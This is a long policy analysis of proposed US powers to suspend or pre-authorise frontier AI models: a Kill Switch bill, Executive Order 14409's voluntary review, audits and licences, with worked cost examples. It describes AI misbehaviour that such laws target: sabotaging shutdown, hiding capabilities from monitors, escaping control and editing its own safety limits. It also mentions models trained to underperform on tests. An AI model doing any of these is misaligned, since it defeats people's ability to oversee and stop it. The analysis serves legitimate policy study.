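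The bill has not become law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will then have more influence as chair of the House Democratic caucus.

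The bill would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar connection, if it meets two tests:

- The computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test protects small companies but could also exempt new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, the government could not have used this power against Fable before 2027, by which time its premium period might have ended. If the phrase means all of a company's large models, Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion easily qualifies. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill's passage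 and every year after, so it could settle which meaning applies.

The department would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a stop, but would not need their agreement. Giving one department the power limits the number of officials who can issue an order. South Korea's informatisation law, by contrast, lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown. If ten agencies each had an independent 2% chance of issuing an order in a given year, the developer would face an 18% chance of receiving at least one that year.

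#### What counts as an incident

The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
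- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody intended, changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own parameters.

Only one of the four requires harm. This lets the government act on early warnings, but it also makes *λ* hard to estimate. Developers might find small acts of concealment fairly often in a model that carries out millions of tasks a day. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

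The definition also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The July break-in began during such a test, as Broadband Breakfast notes, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

The bill's trigger also fits the June order poorly, although the sponsors present the bill as a response to both events. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. At that point, nobody had reported any damage from the Fable jailbreak. Officials could have argued that a model answering forbidden requests was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but a court might have disagreed. A government that wants to act on a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it would need a trigger closer to South Korea's, which covers imminent harm.

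### How much to stop

The department would have to consider requiring developers to build controls that could slow a model down, restrict who uses it, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The shorter list for emergency orders consists of stopping the model, cutting off users, suspending a particular account or pattern of use, and shutting the system down. Officials could still choose something milder, because the list is not exhaustive, but they can only order what a developer is able to do. If the department's rules did not require developers to build the milder controls, officials might have to choose between a complete stop and doing nothing.

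Suppose several companies discover that a model running tasks on their networks has switched off security logs and hidden this. Repairing the model will take 18 days. It earns $37 million a day, or 20% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and network management is a tenth of its work. An older model costs half as much per token but needs 1.4 times as many tokens to do the same job.

The government has three options:

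- In a full stop, customers have to find a replacement themselves. A fifth of the work goes to other suppliers and the rest to the older model.
- In a fallback, the developer automatically sends all requests to the older model, and all the work stays with it.
- In a capability stop, the developer sends only network tasks to the older model.

Suppose also that for every dollar users spend on the model, they normally gain $2 after paying for it. They lose a quarter of this gain on work that moves to the older model. They lose half on work that moves to another supplier, because they have to test the new model and rewrite their instructions.

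| Response | Developer's lost revenue | Users' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | $293m | $400m |
| Fallback to the older model | $200m | $333m |
| Stop limited to network tasks | $20m | $33m |

Switching back to an older model is better for both the developer and its users than a complete shutdown, as long as the older model does not have the same flaw. It might have the flaw if both models were produced by the same training method, and then only a complete shutdown would remove the danger.

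The capability stop is cheapest, but a filter will miss some dangerous requests. Most of the developer's costs continue during a suspension, so its lost profit is close to its lost revenue. On that basis, the fallback costs $480 million more in total than the capability stop. The extra cost is justified only if the filter would let through more than $480 million of expected harm to other people. If the filter prevents 90% of the harm, expected harm without any intervention would have to exceed $4.8 billion over the 18 days.

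Filters also block harmless work, and they affect some customers far more than others. Fable's original safeguards worked much like a capability stop, sending risky requests to Opus 4.8. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Applied (2026). But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding test. A programmer whose work resembled that test would have lost all use of the new model.

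Regulators have previously restricted a product without taking it out of use. In 2023 the American road safety agency recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Perez notes that the recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and that every car stayed on the road.

### Notice and unfinished work

If software built on the model fails when the model is suspended, the developer earns nothing from those customers until they switch. In the example, two days of failure would cost it another $52 million in revenue from the older model. Two days' notice could save most of that. The Kill Switch Act requires no notice before an order takes effect. The developer would have to tell users about the order as soon as practicable and preserve the model's parameters and operating records for investigators.

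Advance notice of a suspension is dangerous when the problem is deliberate misuse, because attackers can keep using the model until the suspension begins. A government could instead stop the dangerous use immediately and give other customers a day or two to prepare.

Software agents carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf, and stopping the model that runs them does not recall messages they have sent or payments they have made. Perez warns that other programs may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. A company could find that an agent had paid half its invoices without recording which ones. The EU's rule for high-risk systems requires them to halt "in a safe state", but Perez found no law that specifies how to reach one.

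### Appeals, time limits and restarting

Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide. If it did not reply, the request would fail.

The developer could therefore have to wait up to seven days for an answer. That would cost $78 million for the single model in the earlier example, at $11.1 million a day, or $1.3 billion if the order covered everything Anthropic sells. Treating silence as a refusal also puts the whole cost of official delay on the developer. If the order lapsed when the department missed its deadline, officials would have a stronger reason to answer on time, but a dangerous model might return because of an administrative mistake.

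The developer would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. If a ruling took six months and the judges did not pause the order, the single-model suspension would cost about $2 billion.

A successful court challenge may achieve little if officials can issue a new order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban, partly because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the judge's ruling had covered only the first. Perez cites research that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill itself may explain some of this damage.

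The bill sets no time limit on a suspension and does not explain how a developer could return its model to service. These are probably its most expensive omissions for investors, because a lasting restriction reduces a company's value far more than a short outage does.

Aviation offers a better example. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting a return date, and later published the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Airlines could resume flights once they had made these corrections, even if the accident investigations were unfinished. A similar rule for AI would specify which tests a repaired model must pass and who would judge the results. The developer could then work on the right repair from the start, which would reduce *D* without returning an unsafe model to the market.

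Perez proposes that emergency orders should also expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. If an order expires after 14 days and the chance of renewal each time is *q*, it lasts 14/(1 − *q*) days on average, including renewals. That is about 18 days if officials renew a fifth of orders, but 70 days if they renew four-fifths. An expiry date therefore helps only if officials seriously reconsider the evidence each time.

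### Penalties and court enforcement

The Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown control, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for example by defying an order. Before fining a company, the department would have to hold a hearing and consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had acted in good faith.

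Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If it defied an order to shut down all its models, the maximum fine would take 11% of that revenue, leaving about $165 million a day. The fine would have been a larger deterrent in the second quarter, when it equalled 16% of daily revenue.

The fine deters defiance better when the order is narrower. At a 70% substitution rate, suspending one model that supplies 20% of revenue costs Anthropic $11.1 million a day, so it would lose money by paying $20 million a day to keep selling the model. Defiance becomes profitable once the model supplies more than about 36% of revenue. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is almost 15 times its daily revenue.

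The EU avoids this problem by linking fines to a company's size. A provider that refuses to withdraw a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the previous year's turnover understates the size of a company that is growing very quickly. The limit for Anthropic would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue, which is less than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and at least $1 billion based on its 2026 revenue.

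Court enforcement matters because no fixed fine can suit every company. The Kill Switch Act would let the department refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction ordering the company to stop. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt and keep raising the fines until it complied. The Attorney General could also act before a violation, whereas a daily fine applies only afterwards.

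### Stopping too late or stopping wrongly

Officials usually have to decide before they know whether a danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *H* the harm it would then cause each day, and *W* the daily cost of stopping the model. An immediate stop is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > *W*

In the network example, the fallback costs the developer and users about $30 million a day. If the suspected flaw would cause $1 billion of harm a day, officials should act when they think there is more than a 3% chance that it exists. If it would cause $100 million a day, the threshold rises to 30%. A low threshold makes sense for catastrophic risks, but most stops would then turn out to be unnecessary.

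Perez's research suggests that governments often fail to stop harmful systems. In a database of 1,213 AI incidents, nobody stopped the system in 972 cases. In 632 of these, a stop would have been possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and suitable technology in the other 126. But among systems that acted with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A law like the Kill Switch Act addresses both problems because it requires developers to build controls and gives officials the power to use them.

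However, the database is not representative. It consists mostly of reported harms, so it is unlikely to include stops that prevented an accident or interrupted a harmless product. Many of the cases in which governments had no legal authority to order a stop involve deepfakes and similar content, which have little in common with a dangerous frontier model. The research therefore supports the claim that governments lack stopping powers, but it cannot show whether late stops are more common than wrongful ones.

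The cost of suspending models depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose officials receive 50 alarming reports and only one describes a real danger. If they respond to each with an 18-day fallback, the 49 false alarms cost about $26 billion. If they instead limit the suspect capability for three days while they test the model, the false alarms cost about $0.4 billion, and officials can then impose a broader stop in the one case that needs it. This approach fails if the harm could happen within hours or if officials cannot test a model in three days, so it works best for a government that already has skilled testers and access to the models.

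Suspending a model can also cause physical harm. If a hospital or an electricity company depends on the model, suspending it could be more dangerous than leaving a minor flaw in place. In such cases *W* includes physical harm as well as money, and the customer needs a working backup before officials act.

### Who should pay for a wrongful stop

The Kill Switch Act offers developers no compensation. The main argument for paying them is that officials who bear none of the cost may stop a model too readily. Compensation would also ease the hold-up problem, in which developers invest less because they fear a later suspension will deprive them of the return.

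Compensating developers in full for every suspension would weaken their incentive to build safe models. In the earlier example, a developer bought $300 million of safeguards because they reduced its expected loss from a suspension by $600 million. If the government had promised to repay the full cost of any suspension, the safeguards would have saved the developer nothing.

Paying only for wrongful stops avoids this problem but requires a definition of "wrongful". If it means that the danger turned out not to exist, a government that correctly acts on 3% risks would have to pay 97% of the time. If it means that officials had no reasonable basis for the order when they made it, payments would be rarer and officials could still take precautions. The narrower definition seems better for catastrophic risks, although a careful developer would sometimes bear the cost of a reasonable mistake by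 officials.

An agency that had to pay for suspensions from its own budget might never dare to stop a large developer's model. The Commerce Department bureau behind the June order had an enforcement budget of $122 million, less than the $200 million that an 18-day suspension costs in the main example. Paying from general government funds would avoid this problem but would put less pressure on officials to be careful.

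Compensating only the developer would also leave most of the loss uncovered. In the network example, users lose more than the developer under all three responses. Thousands of separate claims from users would be slow to process and hard to verify, so a government might help users more by requiring developers to keep an older model ready for them.

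## Designs for authorising models before release

A control that applies before release makes each launch more expensive. The yearly cost to a developer is roughly:

cost = fixed cost + number of reviews × (cost of preparing a review + revenue lost while waiting)

The table lists the main designs from lightest to heaviest. The details of each can vary, especially what happens when officials fail to answer.

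| Design | What the developer submits | Who decides | Time | If officials are silent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A notice, perhaps with test results | The developer | None, or a short notice period | The release goes ahead | Small fixed cost |
| Voluntary early access | The nearly finished model | Formally, the developer | Up to 30 days in the US scheme | The developer may release, at some risk | Delay |
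| Independent audit | Records, systems and interviews with staff | A private auditor reports; the developer decides | Every six months in the US draft | Releases continue | Fixed |
| Approval of each model | The model and evidence of its safety | A regulator | Weeks to years | Depends on the law | Delay and cost per model |
| Developer licence | Evidence about the company's safety practices | A regulator | Once, then at each renewal | The current licence usually continues | Fixed |
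| Hardware licence | Details of the chips and their use | Whoever issues the chips' digital permits | Every few weeks or months | The chips stop or slow down | Fixed, plus the risk of a lapse |

The European Union already requires notification. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes a threshold of computing power, but doesn't need the Commission's consent to sell it. Notifying the Commission costs little more than staff time. Officials who then want to stop the model must use another power.

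### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Developers were giving the US government early access to their models before any order called for it. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

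President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
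3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how much longer the public must wait. If the partner stage lasted 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public launch could come 43 days after the government first received the model. If the premium shrinks evenly to zero over 180 days, a 43-day wait costs 42% of it under the earlier delay formula, compared with 31% for 30 days. The true loss would be smaller, because partners pay for access and the developer can finish its own tests during the review.

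An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have cost 75% of the premium. Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The Brennan Center also says it is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before the government has finished testing or agreed with the developer on a repair. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

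Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic ten days later did not formally contradict the disclaimer. The earlier order also gives developers no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not use it to sue an agency that took longer than 30 days.

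### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the government conduct the review.

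Two reported details affect a developer's costs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves the developer less of its own work to do during the wait. Employees would also have only limited access to the model during the review, and the developer would have to keep it in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Developers use their best models to write code and do research, so a 30-day restriction on staff could slow work on the next model, a cost the delay formula leaves out.

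Excluding open-weight models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them after release. The administration may have decided that a delay would mainly help Chinese open-weight developers, whom an American review would not cover. The exclusion also matters less as long as the best open-weight models remain some months behind the best closed ones.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and the legal basis for it. They reached an agreement with the government that month, but the government declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's 30 October list of withheld records. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records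 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partner names come from confidential customer lists.

These are reasonable grounds for hiding the hacking tests and the names of customers, but weaker grounds for hiding deadlines, the meaning of key terms or the way to challenge a decision. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of 28 groups from left and right draws a similar distinction and adds that secrecy favours the largest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers. Many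 of these developers build models too weak to fall under the framework, but any that expect to reach the threshold next year cannot plan for the rules without reading them.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed unresolved questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects foreign sales, because a British agency that normally tests a model before launch might have to wait for American permission, which could delay the launch in Britain too.

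### Does the scheme work as licensing?

Conner makes the fullest case that the US government now licenses AI models in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI add up to one because the government also sets the standard that models must meet and helps to decide who gets them early. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June from the political right. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes the GPT-5.6 delay as evidence that officials were applying a new policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

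Conner accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to unchecked discretion. Officials could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other party's, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while blocking its rival. These examples are hypothetical, but a secret list of approved partners would make such abuses hard to detect.

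Under the text of Trump's AI order, developers choose whether to take part in the government's review of frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, and a White House official made the same point about GPT-5.6 in July. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed mandatory preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats the scheme as voluntary, but warns that major developers might decline to take part, leaving dangerous models untested.

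The government also has a reason to want early access that doesn't depend on controlling releases. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals benefit from using it to repair those flaws before attackers get the model. The 28 messages about cleared partners fit this purpose, though they also show officials deciding case by case who may use a commercial product.

The text cannot settle the matter, because a developer also has to consider what might happen if it refuses. In the earlier example, the model has a total premium of $225 million and a 30-day wait costs $69 million. If the developer launches without waiting, the government might order the model off sale for the next 90 days, which would cost $169 million. The developer should wait if it thinks the chance of such an order is above 41%. That threshold is lower if it also fears losing government contracts or customers.

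The scheme therefore probably works as release authorisation for closed models with strong hacking abilities whenever officials object to a launch. There is much less evidence that ordinary releases need consent. The scheme is also in some respects worse for developers than a formal licence, which would normally come with written criteria and a right of appeal.

### Audits of the developer

An audit examines how a company manages risk, usually without delaying its releases. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed mandatory audits in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft published on 4 June 2026. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains such models and had revenue of more than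 $500 million in the previous year.

Private firms licensed as "independent verification organizations" would carry out the audits. They would check whether the developer obeyed the law and whether its safety plan reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the danger. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

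Large developers would be audited every six months by auditors with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*. If each audit cost $10 million (an invented figure), a developer would pay $20 million a year however many models it released. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

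Weighing benefits against risks suits the economics of AI better than demanding zero risk. But it requires an auditor to judge the value of a model that may not yet have customers. Developers might also favour lenient auditors if they can choose and pay their own, though auditors have some reason to be strict because they need a government licence.

The draft would also restrict state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This could save developers money by replacing several sets of rules with one. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that in June many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee. The draft's sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate House bill, according to the Washington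 Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from September 2025 (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), would go further. It would require the developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The department could demand the model's code, parameters and training data. A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The rule would also cover open-weight releases.

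The bill sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report rather than a permit, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model even after alarming test results. The bill also sets no deadline, so officials could delay even a safe model by asking for more material, and a developer that refused would be breaking the law.

The minimum fine is about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although a court could impose more. For a company with annual sales of $100 million, or about $274,000 a day, the minimum would be more than three times daily revenue.

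Handing over a model's parameters also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that even under the voluntary scheme, sensitive information about models would make government systems a target. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could lose much of its advantage over rivals.

The bill would create the programme within 90 days of becoming law and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days. The Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it to committee, according to LegisLetter's June 2026 status summary, *S. 2938*.

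### Approval modelled on drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Under full approval, a developer cannot sell a model until a regulator finds it acceptable. Supporters often cite the FDA's approval of new drugs. The agency normally aims to decide within about ten months of accepting an application. That is probably longer than a frontier model can command a premium price, so an AI regulator could place the same burden of proof on developers but would have to decide faster.

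The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design once, and each aircraft then needs only a check that it matches the design and is safe to fly. For a hosted model, this would mean approving one version and letting the developer run as many copies as it liked. Nuclear regulation focuses more on the operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a company to run a particular plant and keeps inspectors there. For AI, this would mean supervising a developer's tests and security throughout the year.

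A president could not create such a system alone. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Export-control law contains no clear permission to approve every new AI model.

The First Amendment could also limit the design. Courts are suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide within a short, fixed time and to go to court if they wanted to keep a film off the screen. If judges treated a model's release as speech, an open-ended review would be much harder to defend than one with a 30-day deadline. Judges might instead decide that a file of numerical parameters is not speech, or that testing a model's hacking ability has nothing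 to do with its opinions. A regulator that judged a model's political answers would have a far weaker case than one that tested its hacking ability.

Executive Order 14409 rejects an "FDA for AI" but could make one easier to build. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable approval system would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous, and the order creates one for cyberattacks. An approval system would still need tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

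### China's filing system

China has the most experience of approving AI services at scale. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. They submit information about their training data, safeguards and test results to a provincial office, which passes the file to the national regulator. The tests cover banned political content as well as discrimination, privacy and other harms.

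In practice, a company waits for the regulator to accept its filing before it opens the service to the public, so filing is more than a simple notice. Silence from officials does not count as acceptance. The process usually takes months, and much of the cost comes from preparing test questions and correcting answers.

The regulator reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. A government can therefore process hundreds of services, though the totals don't include how many companies gave up or how long each application took. A company that adds an already filed model to its own app can often use a simpler local registration instead of repeating the model developer's work. An American system could make the same distinction and spare thousands of small software companies a full filing.

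The Chinese figures are a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Finding out whether a model can plan a new kind of cyberattack needs scarce experts and may take weeks, whereas checking whether a chatbot refuses a list of political questions is routine.

### Licensing developers and chips

A developer licence covers a company's testing, security and management, and lets it release models without seeking approval for each one. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that governments should decide whom to regulate based on the company rather than the model, because a model's abilities depend partly on the computing power and software around it. The group suggests covering developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models,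 or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

An agency's failure to decide does less harm under a developer licence, because American administrative law generally keeps a federal licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The danger is that revocation could stop everything the developer sells, so a sensible law would let the regulator restrict one model before revoking the whole licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That rule would have barred Pentagon staff from reviewing Anthropic's models during their dispute in 2026.

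A government could enforce licences through the chips that train and run models. In a design called offline licensing, each chip contains a secure component that accepts digitally signed permits, which the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet. Each permit covers a set amount of computation or a set period. When it runs out, the chip stops working or slows down until the owner loads a new permit.

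Licensing chips would be hard to evade, and it could also control someone running an open-weight model on licensed chips. But a chip cannot easily distinguish dangerous training from weather forecasting, so officials would need other evidence of what the owner was doing. Older chips and foreign chips without the licensing component would escape control. If Anthropic's permits lapsed by mistake for a single day, it could lose nearly as much in sales as in the main example of an 18-day suspension of one model. A grace period would reduce this risk but give rule-breakers more time.

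### Three designs applied to one model

Suppose a developer launches a model with a total premium of $225 million, as before, and improves it with six updates over the next half-year. Each update earns a further premium that starts at $0.5 million a day and falls steadily to zero over 60 days, totalling $15 million. Preparing each government review costs $3 million, and rivals do not have to wait.

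- Under a fixed deadline, every review takes 30 days, and the developer can release the model if officials have not objected by then.
- Under an open-ended review, half of the decisions take 30 days, 30% take 90 days and 20% take 180 days.
- A developer licence costs $100 million a year, or $50 million for the half-year, and lets the company release the model and its updates at once.

The table gives the expected cost to this developer and to one with a tenth of the sales but the same review and licence costs.

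| Design | Large developer | Smaller developer |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day deadline, original model only | $72m | $10m |
| 30-day deadline, every update too | $157m | $35m |
| Open-ended review, every update too | $230m | $42m |
| Developer licence | $50m | $50m |

The large developer prefers the licence, and would prefer it even more if the licence covered several of its models. The licence is the most expensive choice for the smaller company. A law could let companies choose between a licence and separate reviews, or charge smaller companies less.

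The open-ended review may still be better for the public. For the original model alone, its delays cost the large developer $61 million more on average than the 30-day deadline does. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a review always discovers the danger if completed but never does otherwise. Half of the reviews take longer than 30 days, so the deadline adds a 0.5% chance of releasing a dangerous model. The longer review is then worthwhile if the harm would exceed about $12 billion, not counting what customers lose by waiting.

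A licence without reviews would make the government rely on the developer's own tests. A compromise is to review each new model for 30 days but let a licensed developer release updates freely. In the example, this costs the large developer $122 million, which is less than a 30-day review of every update would cost.

A deadline can also fail in practice. Officials might keep pausing it by asking more questions, or object to every model they haven't had time to test. To prevent this, a law could limit them to one pause and require a written reason for any objection. It would also need to fund enough testers. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the American scheme, has lost a third of its staff.

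### Why updates strain the approval of single models

Anthropic gave Fable a new classifier three weeks after its launch and released two more versions of the model within six months. If five developers each made a change every two weeks, a regulator that had to approve every change would receive 130 applications a year. If each application took one team 30 days, the regulator would need 11 teams. It would need two teams if it reviewed only major models and each developer submitted four a year.

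Delays grow faster than the number of applications. In a standard model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average time from submission to decision is:

time in years = 1/(reviews the office can finish in a year − applications it receives in a year)

An office that can finish 24 reviews a year takes an average of one month to decide an application, including waiting time, if it receives 12 a year. The average rises to three months at 20 applications and a year at 23. Requiring a busy office to review a few minor updates as well could therefore delay every important model behind them in the queue.

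Reviewing every change can also make customers less safe. If Anthropic had needed a 30-day approval for its repair to Fable's safeguards, either the flawed version would have stayed on sale or the suspension would have lasted longer. A regulator could let developers install urgent safety repairs at once and test them afterwards.

Other regulators already require less review for some changes than for others. The Federal Aviation Administration has a simpler process for minor changes to an aircraft's design than for major ones. A nuclear plant's operator can make some changes without prior permission if they raise the risk of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. The FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the agency has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

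These methods are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a small amount of extra training can improve a dangerous ability that nobody intended to change. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning and releasing the parameters. This definition covers important changes that leave the parameters untouched, such as giving a chatbot control of a computer. But it is partly circular, since a developer must already know something about the risk to decide whether it needs an assessment.

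A rule based on test results would be clearer. The developer would run the same tests on every update and send the results to the regulator. It could release the update immediately if the scores stayed within the range the regulator had approved, but would need a new review if they rose above it. The developer would pay for the tests each time but would wait for a review only when the scores exceeded the approved range. The regulator would have to keep some tests secret and repeat a sample itself, so that a developer could not train its models to appear less capable than they are.

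## What developers, investors and campaigners want

On 10 June 2026, two days before the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market, the company's chief executive published an essay arguing that governments should have that kind of power. Many of the companies and campaigners who joined the argument that summer also accepted some government control over the most dangerous models. They disagreed about how far that control should go, who should exercise it and what rules should bind the officials.

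### Anthropic

In an essay, Dario Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs. He argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that developers should have to put frontier models through rigorous tests and audits. If a model failed, its release should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version called the *Advanced AI Framework*. Its rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish the results and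 hire an independent evaluator.

Anthropic lists four situations in which a government agency could step in:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

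The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse of these powers. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy, require it to treat equally capable models alike, forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, or combine these limits.

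The Commerce Department could hardly have issued the June order under that last restriction, because officials relied on a report from Amazon and their own judgement, neither of which is on Anthropic's list. The restriction would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it could leave officials waiting for an evaluator to confirm an urgent danger. Anthropic would partly address this problem by allowing emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

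On the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those principles. The company has an interest in equal treatment, since a delay costs a developer far less when its rivals have to wait too. But its proposal would also let an agency hold back Anthropic's entire next generation of models.

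### The administration

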